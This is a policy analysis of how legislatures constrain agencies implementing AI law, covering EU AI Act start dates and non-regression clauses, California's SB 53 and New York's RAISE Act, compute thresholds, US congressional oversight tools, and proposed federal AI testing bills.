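In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk duties start after it had decided that enough standards and guidelines were available. The duties on uses such as hiring and credit would have begun six months after that decision, and those on AI in regulated products twelve months after it. If the Commission made no decision, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

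Parliament and the Council removed the condition and kept the two final dates. In the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute reprints, Article 113 lists the dates on which the duties "shall apply".

This took less power from the Commission than it seems to. Under the proposal, the Commission could have brought the duties forward but not delayed them past the final dates. If it had declared the standards ready on 1 February 2027, the hiring rules would have begun on 1 August, four months earlier than they now will. An early start was unlikely because only one harmonised standard had been published by October 2026. Giving up that slim chance gave companies and regulators a date they could plan for. A conditional start with no final date would have been far more dangerous, because the Commission could have postponed the duties indefinitely by finding the standards inadequate.

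The start date also determines which systems escape the duties. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling software for ranking job applicants in October 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The sixteen-month delay gave companies more time to launch systems that may never come under the rules. Whether an update brings such a system under them still depends on the vague word "significant".

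### Clauses that forbid a lower level of protection

Legislators who want the implementing body to adapt a duty can add a non-regression clause, which forbids that body from lowering the level of protection when it does so. The AI Act and its 2026 amendments use several versions of this clause.

| Provision | What the Commission may or must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6(6) to (8) | Change the conditions under which a system escapes the high-risk duties | Must not decrease the "overall level of protection" that the Act provides |
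| AI Act, Article 7(3) | Remove a use from the high-risk list | The use must no longer pose significant risks, and the removal must not decrease the overall level of protection "under Union law" |
| AI Act, Article 2(13) | Limit duties for AI in regulated products | Product law must protect people at least as well as the duty concerned, and the Act's overall level of protection must not fall |
| Machinery Regulation, Article 8 | Add safeguards for high-risk AI in machines | Must "ensure a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act |
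| Aviation safety regulation | Adopt rules on AI safety components in aviation | The AI Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" |

Small differences in wording matter. If the Commission removed software for ranking job applicants from the high-risk list, it could argue under Article 7(3) that data protection and equality law still protected applicants, because the test there is whether protection under EU law as a whole would fall. The test in Article 6 is whether protection under the AI Act alone would fall, so the same argument would carry less weight.

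The aviation wording is the weakest, since officials can take a requirement into account and then decide against it. The machinery wording is firmer because the Commission must make sure that its safeguards reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight, as well as the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents. But MEPs have only two months to object to the machinery act, extendable by two, compared with three months, extendable by three, under the AI Act.

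A non-regression clause can also apply to guidance. Article 63 requires the Commission to write guidelines on simpler quality management for small companies "without affecting the level of protection". This clause, like the guidelines, would be hard to enforce in court. The power to change the compute threshold has no such clause.

### How would a court test the "overall level of protection"?

The courts have had no reason to interpret these clauses, because the Commission has not yet used the powers they limit. EU judges usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission, but they step in if it made an obvious error, overlooked relevant evidence or gave inadequate reasons. A government that sued would therefore have to show more than disagreement from its own experts.

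The nearest precedents come from labour law. An EU directive on fixed-term work forbids governments to cite it as a reason for reducing the "general level of protection" of workers. In *Angelidaki* (2009), a case about Greek municipal workers, the Court of Justice held that a reduction counts only if it is large enough to affect the national rules on fixed-term work as a whole. In *Sorge* (2010), the Court considered an Italian reform under which contracts for temporary replacements no longer had to name the absent employee. It thought such a change would not lower the general level of protection if it affected a limited group of workers or if other safeguards offset it.

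Those cases concerned national laws, and the judges might be stricter with the Commission, which has only the powers the legislators gave it. But if the judges read "overall" in the AI Act as they read "general" in the directive, the Commission could make many small reductions, none of them large enough to breach the clause.

Article 2(13) guards against this better than the others because it also requires each duty to be compared separately. Suppose the Commission exempts makers of AI that detects skin cancer from the AI Act's duty to look for bias in their training data, because medical device law requires clinical evidence. That evidence might show that the software works well on average but reveal little about patients with dark skin. If "overall" were the only test, the Commission could argue that the requirement for clinical evidence made up for the missing bias check. Under Article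 2(13), it must also show that medical device law protects people as well as the bias duty does.

The product law must give equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights". Because the text says "or" instead of "and", a lawyer for the Commission could still argue that equal protection of safety is enough, even if the product law ignores discrimination.

### Strict defaults

A strict default is a demanding rule that takes effect automatically if the agency fails to act. The best-known example is in the American law on hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress, impatient with the Environmental Protection Agency's slowness in regulating toxic waste dumping in landfills, amended the law to ban land disposal of hazardous wastes in stages. The agency could prevent a ban by setting treatment standards or by finding that a particular disposal method was safe. If it did neither for a listed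 waste by May 1990, the law provided that "such hazardous waste shall be prohibited from land disposal".

Lawyers call such a clause a hammer. A chemical company would otherwise gain from every month of delay, but under a hammer it needs the rule to keep using landfills, so its lobbyists press the agency to finish.

The agency issued its rules on solvents and dioxins on time in November 1986, and the last main set on the day of the deadline, 8 May 1990. Congress had attached a milder default to the wastes due in 1988 and 1989. Companies could still use landfills that met certain technical standards if they certified that they had no practical way to treat the waste. The agency left many of the wastes due in 1988 without standards at that stage. This suggests that the severity of the default mattered, although these wastes also posed different technical problems.

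A hammer provision makes an agency act but doesn't ensure that its rules are strict. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the 1990 rules because they let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them. An agency facing such a deadline may well choose whatever standard it can finish in time.

Ordinary deadlines have a much worse record. A 1985 study by two American environmental institutes found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only about 14% of the deadlines in its statutes. In 2008, Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell looked at agencies across the federal government and concluded that statutory deadlines sped up rulemaking only modestly. Someone can usually sue over a missed deadline, but a court will often set a later one.

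The AI Act sets a strict default for AI in lifts, toys and medical devices, but not for AI in machinery. Legislators could have applied the Act's requirements to machines from 2 August 2028 until the Commission's safeguards took effect. Manufacturers would then have had a reason to want those safeguards on time.

A hammer provision works only if companies and officials believe that the legislature will let it take effect. The AI Act's original start date for high-risk duties, August 2026, was a hammer of a kind, because the duties would have applied whether or not the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council postponed it a few days beforehand, which gives companies reason to doubt that the new December 2027 date will hold.

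### California and New York

Two American states have put much of this into practice for the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027.

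| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | The same |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Who can change these limits | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology, starting by 1 January 2027 | The legislature, with yearly reports from a new state office from 1 January 2028, which may recommend changes |
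| Rules that officials may write | Rules accepting an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents | The same, plus a broad general power |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation. The final text allows officials only to recommend changes. The one substantial rulemaking power has its own version of a non-regression clause. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting system in place of the state's only if the federal requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must withdraw its acceptance if that stops being true. In New York, developers who use the federal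 route must also send the state a copy of every incident report.

SB 53 also requires judges to interpret it liberally in favour of its purposes. This could help the attorney general if a developer argued for a narrow reading, although a judge could hardly use it to change a number in the law.

A legislature can withhold discretion from officials and still give it to the companies it regulates. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer chooses which capabilities count as dangerous and what precautions it will take. A company that finds its framework too demanding can rewrite it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It can also choose how often to send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, as long as the schedule is reasonable. SB 53 would score low for discretion on a measure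 like Epstein and O'Halloran's, which counts powers given to the executive, because most of the discretion in the law belongs to the companies.

New York limited some of that discretion. Its office must agree to any schedule other than every three months, and developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, has broad powers to make rules and enforce the law. The department could use these powers to specify what a detailed description must contain, or it could accept a page of generalities. Each developer pays a charge that funds the office, which should make the office harder to underfund. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports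 that the office had opened registration by mid-November and that the attorney general had set up a separate team to enforce the law.

The RAISE Act's history also shows that vague drafting can give opponents a reason to reopen a law. When Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to amend it. The revision replaced much of the text with California's. The original covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The revision widened the definition by dropping the cost test, so a cheaper model can now qualify on computing power alone.

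### When the number goes out of date

Both states chose the 10^26 threshold to pick out the most advanced models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading developer, so this information is first-hand. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning. California's careful counting rule therefore doesn't put these models over the threshold.

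Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer under SB 53, because, as a reply to that post points out, "most" means its largest models may have exceeded the threshold. But the duties to publish a risk summary at release and to report serious incidents apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic could release a highly capable model below the threshold and publish nothing about its dangers without breaking these rules. It does publish long safety reports, but SB 53 was supposed to make such reports compulsory.

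SB 53's whistleblower rules depend less on a compute threshold than other parts of the law do. They protect certain employees of a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any "foundation model", a term with no compute threshold. An engineer who assesses such risks could warn the attorney general about a smaller model and still be protected against dismissal. However, this protection applies only if the company has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

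The threshold has aged quickly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain at roughly sixfold a year. If a given ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

C = C₀ / 6^t

At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations when a law passes needs 10^25 about fifteen months later, and less than 3 × 10^24 after two years. The estimate is uncertain and the pace may change, but even at half that rate, dangerous models would soon fall below a fixed compute threshold.

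The same threshold can also catch too many models, because developers spend more on training each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, similarly concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. These forecasts may be too high, since Kaplan writes that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic's models used.

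Regulators therefore have reasons both to raise the compute threshold and to lower it. Raising it would exempt models that are no longer remarkable, but also more of the remarkable models that were trained efficiently. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already recommended that regulators use compute only to pick out models for a closer look, update the threshold and add other measures. Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. However, applying this threshold would require knowing how much compute the largest run used, and a single enormous run could suddenly exempt several dangerous models.

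Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that laboratories use it to decide when to slow down. It would reflect efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But as Kaplan points out, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A law that relied on loss alone could miss a model that became dangerous during that stage.

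### Why some discretion helps

Callander and Krehbiel's *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (2012) argues that legislators can do better by leaving an agency free to adjust policy when changing circumstances alter a law's effects and legislators cannot agree on an update. In the paper's model, a policy p produces the outcome x = p + ω, where ω stands for circumstances. After the first period, ω shifts up or down by γ with equal probability. Under a fixed statute p stays the same, so the outcome moves, whereas an agency with enough freedom changes p to cancel the shift.

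Suppose the legislature wants a strictness of 60 on the 100-point scale used earlier and writes a fixed rule that delivers it. Technology then changes so that the same rule delivers either 35 or 85, and legislators are too divided to respond. An agency that prefers 45 would have delivered 45 in either case. In the model, the harm to a legislator grows with the square of the distance from the preferred outcome. The fixed rule misses by 25 points, for a harm of 625, while the agency misses by 15, for a harm of 225. If technology had moved the outcome by only 10 points, the fixed rule would have done better, with a harm of 100.

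After circumstances shift, a legislator gains from delegating if the agency's bias is smaller than the shift. Callander and Krehbiel find that legislators who could never agree on a particular new policy may still agree to delegate, because nearly all of them dislike unpredictable swings. They also find that legislators rarely eliminate the swings, because those who control the agenda can use the threat of change to win something for themselves.

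AI changes fast, which favours delegation. In California, which has not delegated the power to change SB 53's computing threshold, an update requires a new law. The Department of Technology's first advice is due by 1 January 2027, and a bill based on it would ordinarily take effect at the start of 2028. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it will by then be 1/36 of what it was when SB 53 came into force. The European Commission could lower its own threshold by a delegated act within months, and can already designate a dangerous model below it.

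The model assumes, however, that the agency notices the change and responds. The Commission has not yet used its delegated powers, and an unused power does no more than a fixed statute. The model also treats shifts in either direction as equally likely, whereas efficiency gains push in one direction, allowing increasingly capable AI models to fall below a fixed compute threshold.

Callander and Krehbiel also analyse statutes that let an agency choose only within set limits. A legislature could set a one-sided limit for a compute threshold, letting officials lower the number themselves but requiring a new law to raise it. The AI Act already contains similar one-way powers, such as the power to require outside assessment for more high-risk uses. A one-sided limit would prevent lenient officials from raising the threshold while letting strict ones keep up with the technology. However, makers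 of harmless models above the threshold would have to wait for the legislature to exempt them.

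## How does the US Congress control agencies without a veto of its own?

Congress controls agencies mainly through spending laws, hearings and new statutes, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that neither chamber may cancel an agency's decision by its own vote. These tools are better at stopping an agency than at making it act. They also work best when the agency has a statute to carry out, and Congress has passed none on testing advanced AI models.

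### Fifty years of legislative vetoes

From 1932 to 1983, Congress often gave the executive a power on condition that legislators could cancel particular uses of it. The first such law let President Herbert Hoover reorganise the federal government, and in return he had offered each chamber the right to reject his plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) describes later laws that gave the veto to one chamber, to both together, or to a single committee. Several presidents doubted that this was constitutional, but they kept signing the laws because they wanted the powers. By 1975 Congress had put 295 such procedures into 196 statutes, according to a count quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha*.

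A one-chamber veto was easier to use than the European Parliament's right to object, since it needed only a majority of those voting. But legislative vetoes did not always protect the public. Used-car dealers lobbied hard against a Federal Trade Commission rule that would have made them disclose known defects to buyers, and in 1982 both chambers vetoed it. The courts later held that veto invalid, but the rule the Commission issued in 1984 omitted the requirement.

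The veto also gave Congress influence over agencies without a vote. Harold Bruff and Ernest Gellhorn studied five federal programmes in 1977 and found that agencies bargained over their rules with congressional committees, often after interest groups had complained to the committees. Kaeding describes something similar in Brussels, and it raises the same worry about who benefits.

### Why the Supreme Court ended it

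Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa ran out in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because he had good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. The law let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision. The House did so in the cases of Chadha and five others, without debate or a recorded vote.

The Supreme Court sided with Chadha. Under the Constitution, a bill becomes law only if both chambers pass it (bicameralism) and it then goes to the president to sign or veto (presentment). Chief Justice Burger's majority opinion held that these requirements apply to any action by Congress that changes the legal rights of people outside the legislature. The House's vote had taken away Chadha's right to stay in the country, so it also had to pass the Senate and go to the president. The Court assumed for the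 sake of argument that the veto was useful, but held that it still had to comply with the Constitution.

Justice White, dissenting, pointed out that agencies make binding rules every day without a vote in either chamber. He found it odd that Congress should need the full legislative process to stop those rules. White thought the ruling left Congress with two bad options: writing statutes detailed enough to cover every case, or giving its power away.

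The Supreme Court struck down only the legislative veto and left the executive's power in place. Courts have generally done the same in later cases, so agencies kept powers that Congress had granted on the condition that it could veto their use. A legislature that adds a legally doubtful control to an AI statute runs the same risk, which it can reduce by stating in the statute that the delegated power ends if a court strikes down the control.

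Congress has nevertheless kept passing legislative vetoes, nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013, according to a survey that the Congressional Research Service cites. Courts would not enforce them, but agencies may still comply, particularly when the committee whose approval they are supposed to seek also decides their budget. Fisher discusses the survival of these vetoes in *The Legislative Veto: Invalidated, It Survives*.

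### The Congressional Review Act

In 1996 Congress created a faster way to pass an ordinary law overturning an agency rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) sets out the steps.

1. The agency sends its rule to both chambers and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The rule cannot take effect before then.
2. A member of Congress introduces a joint resolution of disapproval within 60 days, not counting long recesses. The Act prescribes the wording, so the resolution cancels the whole rule and nobody can amend it.
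3. After 20 days, 30 senators can take the resolution out of committee. The Senate then debates it for at most ten hours and decides by simple majority, so opponents cannot filibuster, or talk the measure to death. The House has no comparable fast track.
4. The president signs or vetoes the resolution. Congress can override a veto with two thirds of the votes in each chamber.
5. If the resolution becomes law, the rule loses its force as though it had never applied. The agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form" unless a later law allows it to.

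If Congress ends its session within 60 working days of receiving a rule, the next session gets a full new period to act on it. A new Congress can therefore cancel rules that agencies issued in a departing president's last months.

| Congress | President who signed | Rules overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | George W. Bush | 1 |
| 2017–2018 | Donald Trump | 16 |
| 2021–2022 | Joe Biden | 3 |
| 2025–2026, to October | Donald Trump | 23 |

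Congress has overturned 43 agency rules under the Congressional Review Act in thirty years. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Congressional Review Act* counts 91,730 rules that agencies submitted between 1996 and June 2025. Congress had overturned 36 of them by then, or about one in 2,500, according to the foundation, which favours less regulation. By comparison, the European Parliament blocks about one delegated act in a hundred.

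The need for the president's signature explains much of the difference. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists 43 repealed rules, 42 of which dated from the previous administration. The exception, a 2017 rule on arbitration clauses in financial contracts, came from an agency whose director Barack Obama had appointed. No president has yet signed the repeal of a rule made by his own appointees. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* counts 17 resolutions vetoed by December 2025, 11 of them by Biden, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes. If everyone votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain a veto and keep the rule in place.

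Suppose an agency weakens an AI safety duty in the first year of a president's term, with the president's approval. Majorities in both chambers pass a resolution disapproving the change, but the president vetoes it and the weaker rule stays. By the time a new president takes office, the period for fast-track disapproval has normally ended.

Congress has recently found a way around that time limit. The period starts only when Congress receives the rule, and agencies often do not submit documents they don't regard as rules. In Senate practice, the period can instead start with a GAO opinion that such a document counts as a rule. In April 2026 Congress overturned a January 2023 order that had closed federal land in Minnesota to new mining. In a commentary that month for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Susan Dudley and Steve Balla write that Congress has begun to use the Act in unanticipated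 ways. If an agency loosened an AI duty through a guidance document and did not send it to Congress, Congress might still be able to challenge the document years later.

Alex Acs concluded in a 2019 study that Congress's power to overturn regulations restrains agencies when they write them. If so, the Congressional Review Act has some effect even in years when Congress overturns nothing. An agency that fears being overturned might drop a strict rule as readily as a lax one.

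### What disapproval cannot do

A disapproval can restore a stricter rule only if one existed before. In September 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency dropped its limits on methane from new oil and gas wells. Congress and President Biden cancelled that decision in June 2021, which restored the 2016 limits. This is the clearest case of Congress using the Act to restore a weakened rule. Most of the other resolutions removed requirements, including rules on workplace injuries, internet privacy and pollution from coal mines.

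For a new AI statute, there would usually be no older rule to return to. If Congress disapproved a lax rule on testing, companies would have no testing rule to follow until the agency wrote another. Because the Act bans similar rules, the new one would have to be clearly different, and a company could argue that a stricter rule with the same structure was too similar. It is unclear how different the new rule must be, because the Act does not define this and most courts hold that they may not review the question.

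Two earlier cases suggest what to expect when Congress cancels a rule. In 2001 it cancelled a Labor Department rule on repetitive strain and other ergonomic injuries, and the department has issued no general ergonomics standard since. In 2017 Congress cancelled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made oil and mining companies disclose what they pay foreign governments, but left in place the statute that required the commission to write one. The commission adopted a replacement in December 2020 that required less detailed disclosure.

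The Act also does not help Congress when an agency does too little, because Congress cannot use it to order a rule, an inspection or a fine. It does not cover presidential actions or orders to individual companies.

The Congressional Research Service describes an alternative, the approval procedure, under which an executive proposal takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution in favour. The president has no reason to veto approval of his own proposal, so the outcome depends on Congress. The REINS Act, a repeatedly introduced bill, would apply this procedure to every major rule, which would delay strict safety rules as well as lax ones. An AI statute could apply it only to measures that loosen a duty. The Commerce Department could then lower a compute threshold on its own but would need a vote in Congress to raise it. Lawyers dispute whether the REINS Act would be constitutional,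 since one chamber could defeat a rule by doing nothing. The objection is weaker if the statute lets the agency propose loosening the duty but never gives it the power to do so.

### Spending riders

Congress funds most agencies through yearly spending laws, and it can add clauses, called limitation riders, that forbid them to spend money on particular activities. Jason MacDonald's 2010 study found hundreds of these riders in a typical year, and more when Congress and the president disagreed. A president can veto a rider only by vetoing the whole spending bill, which could close government offices, so a rider gives Congress more leverage than a resolution of disapproval.

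A spending rider can stop an agency from loosening a duty. From the early 1980s until 2008, Congress barred the Interior Department from spending money to lease much of the American coast for oil drilling. The department kept its legal power to offer leases but could not pay anyone to prepare them. The ban ended when Congress left it out of the next spending law. A similar rider could bar the Commerce Department from spending money to raise an AI threshold.

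Riders can also suspend protections. In December 2014 Congress used a spending law to suspend a requirement that truck drivers take two nights off in a row before starting a new working week. Few members may notice a rider, because it is a short clause in a very long law that they must pass quickly.

Like disapproval, a spending rider mostly stops agencies from doing things. Congress can give an agency more money for inspectors, but it can't make them inspect well by banning spending. It can, however, withhold money for something officials value until they comply, as it did with the defence secretary's travel budget.

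### Do hearings change what agencies do?

Robert McGrath's 2013 study of hearings in the decades after the Second World War found that committees hold more oversight hearings when their views are further from the executive's. Oversight therefore increases when legislators have most reason to expect drift, but Congress watches agencies least when it agrees with the president, even if both have moved away from the statute.

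It is harder to establish whether hearings work. Brian Feinstein reported in 2018 that agency failings were roughly a fifth less likely to recur if they had been the subject of a hearing. Committees may choose problems for hearings that agencies find easy to fix, so the true effect could be smaller.

Charles Shipan (2004) examined how closely the Food and Drug Administration monitored companies over almost fifty years. He found that whether the agency responded to Congress depended on how its aims compared with those of the committees and the full chambers. As in the earlier bargaining example, an agency is safe from Congress when the groups that would have to act together against it disagree.

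Congress can lose influence over an agency when more committees oversee it. Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin (2014) surveyed more than 2,000 senior federal officials to compare how much influence Congress and the White House had over each agency. Congress had less influence relative to the White House over agencies that dealt with more committees. Each committee gives its members publicity and contact with donors, but an agency that receives ten different demands can choose the one it prefers. The survey measured officials' impressions, which may differ from actual influence. Still, Congress could face the same problem with AI, which falls under many committees because it affects commerce, defence, energy, science and homeland security.

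Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, reports Lewis's earlier finding that agencies with more independence from the president follow Congress more closely. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal, so it is now harder for Congress to give agencies this kind of independence.

### State committees that can suspend rules

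Some state legislatures still have a version of the veto that Congress lost. In a survey analyzed by Brian Gerber, Cherie Maestas and Nelson Dometrius (2005), state agency heads reported more legislative influence over their rules where legislators could review and stop a rule before it took effect. Like the federal survey, this one measured officials' perceptions and does not show whether the rules became stricter or laxer.

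Illinois has a joint committee of twelve legislators, any eight of whom can block an agency's rule. In May 2020 the governor's administration withdrew an emergency rule that made it a crime for businesses to open in breach of pandemic orders, just before the committee was due to discuss it. The threat of a veto was enough to remove a safety measure. Illinois now has a law on advanced AI models, SB 315, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups it with those of California and New York. Eight members of the committee could block any rules that officials write under it.

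In Wisconsin, a legislative committee repeatedly blocked a rule that made it professional misconduct for therapists to practice conversion therapy, which tries to change a patient's sexual orientation. It also held up new safety standards for commercial buildings. In July 2025 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the committee could not do this, for much the same reasons as in *Chadha*. A small committee can act faster than a full legislature, but lobbyists also have fewer people to persuade.

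### What Loper Bright gave to the courts

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. For the previous forty years they had followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which they accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge.

*Chevron* began with a looser reading of a safety law. The Reagan administration let a factory count as a single source of pollution, so its owner could install new equipment without the strictest permit if total emissions did not rise. An environmental group sued and won, but in 1984 the Supreme Court reversed the decision because it found the administration's reading reasonable. Today the judges would have to decide whether it was the best reading.

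The change could help protect a clearly worded AI duty. Suppose a statute requires companies to report any "loss of control" of a model, and officials decide that only a loss lasting a full day counts. Under *Chevron*, a judge might have let that stand. Now the judge would decide the best reading of the statute, and a one-day minimum that appears nowhere in it would probably fail.

A court can reject an agency's narrow reading of a law only if someone sues. Companies that the reading exempts from reporting have no reason to. A safety group must show that the reading has concretely harmed its members, which is difficult when the harm is a somewhat higher risk of a disaster. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue either. A company that considers a reading too strict can sue at once, because it bears the cost of complying. The plaintiffs in *Loper Bright*, for example, were fishing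 companies that objected to paying for observers on their boats.

Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker studied more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and about 39% when judges decided the question afresh. The gap suggests how much agencies' success rate may fall, but it overstates the doctrine's effect because judges did not choose the method at random. If agencies now lose more often, and industry brings most of the cases, courts will overturn more strict readings than lenient ones.

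*Loper Bright* changes less where a statute expressly leaves a decision to officials. If Congress tells an agency to require "appropriate" safeguards, judges will mostly check that the agency stayed within its authority and gave reasons. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that decisions not to enforce are generally for the agency alone, so courts do not normally review them.

Postell (2026) thinks the end of *Chevron* gives Congress an opportunity. He argues that the Court should either revive limits on delegation or reverse *Chadha*, which is still in force. In his view, if agencies are not making law when they issue rules, then Congress is not making law when it cancels one and should not need the president's signature. Justice White made a similar argument.

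### Federal AI testing without a statute

The federal government tests advanced AI models under an executive order. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with agencies on national security assessments, and ruled out compulsory licensing. That month the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The United States had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

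Congress enacted no duty here that could be weakened in implementation. The president can relax the framework, stop using it or revoke the order without breaching any duty set by Congress. Congress did enact the export control law, but that law serves national security and foreign policy, and the Commerce Department decides when to use it.

Legislators also know little about what the framework contains. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished it in August but did not publish it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, or whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. That last question matters to the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to the same models. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, describes Democrats' sustained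 effort to get answers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, is supposed to be independent, but the president may also be gaining influence over it. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News. If Lewis is right about independent agencies, this will make the centre less responsive to Congress.

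The Congressional Review Act is almost no use here. It does not cover the president's order or Commerce's letter to a single company. If GAO decided that the framework was a rule, the Act still would not help those who want more testing, because Congress could at most cancel the framework, which would reduce testing.

Hearings are more promising. Democrats made large gains in the November 2026 elections. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects congressional oversight to increase in the coming year, and advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government and their rules on keeping documents before the inquiries begin. Recipients can ignore a letter from the minority party, but a committee's majority can issue subpoenas. Subpoenas can still take years to produce testimony. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April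 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after the president he had served had left office. Companies have weaker grounds for refusing a subpoena than the White House does, so committees may learn more about the framework from the developers who take part in it.

A spending law could go further. Congress could withhold part of a White House office's budget until the relevant committees had received the framework, or forbid CAISSI to spend money on assessments that it does not share with them. It could also fund more testers. Congress would still need a statute to require developers to submit models.

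### What the pending bills would add

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would legally require much of the testing. It would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of the rules and let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The table shows how the bill would let Congress or others check that officials carry it out.

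| Provision | What it offers | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Three sets of rules due within 180 days | A date to which Congress can hold the department | No penalty, and outside assessments cannot start until the department licenses an assessor |
| Copies of emergency orders to four committees within three days, and reports twice a year | Prompt, detailed information on each order | The clause does not call for reports on dangers where the secretary decided not to act |
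| Yearly GAO report on the assessors | An outside check on whether they are independent of the industry | It does not cover the department's own enforcement |
| Published review of the thresholds every two years | Public reasons for each decision | The department may raise the thresholds but not lower them |
| State attorneys general may receive reports and sue | Enforcers whom the president does not control | In disputes over outside assessment, a federal lawsuit can pause theirs |

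The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California and New York. The under secretary could raise the threshold by regulation, but only after deciding that the new level still captured the models that pose catastrophic risks. That could weaken the law by exempting more models. The under secretary could not lower the threshold, so covering a dangerous model below it would take a new law.

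The secretary alone would appoint the under secretary, so the Senate would get no vote on the person who writes the rules. Reports that companies' outside assessors send to the department would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so fewer outsiders could raise an alarm.

An initial emergency order lasts at most 45 days and a final one at most 90, after which the secretary must make a new finding to renew it. These limits protect companies from restrictions that are no longer justified. An assessor who finds an imminent danger must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary may decide not to act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, these powers would also be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on such grounds, so officials could no longer use export controls instead.

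The bill's best safeguard against federal failure to enforce the law is that state attorneys general could enforce it too. If the Justice Department ignored a violation, a state that had opted in could seek up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. States could enforce the federal standard but not keep a stricter one, so weakening the federal rules would also weaken what states could enforce.

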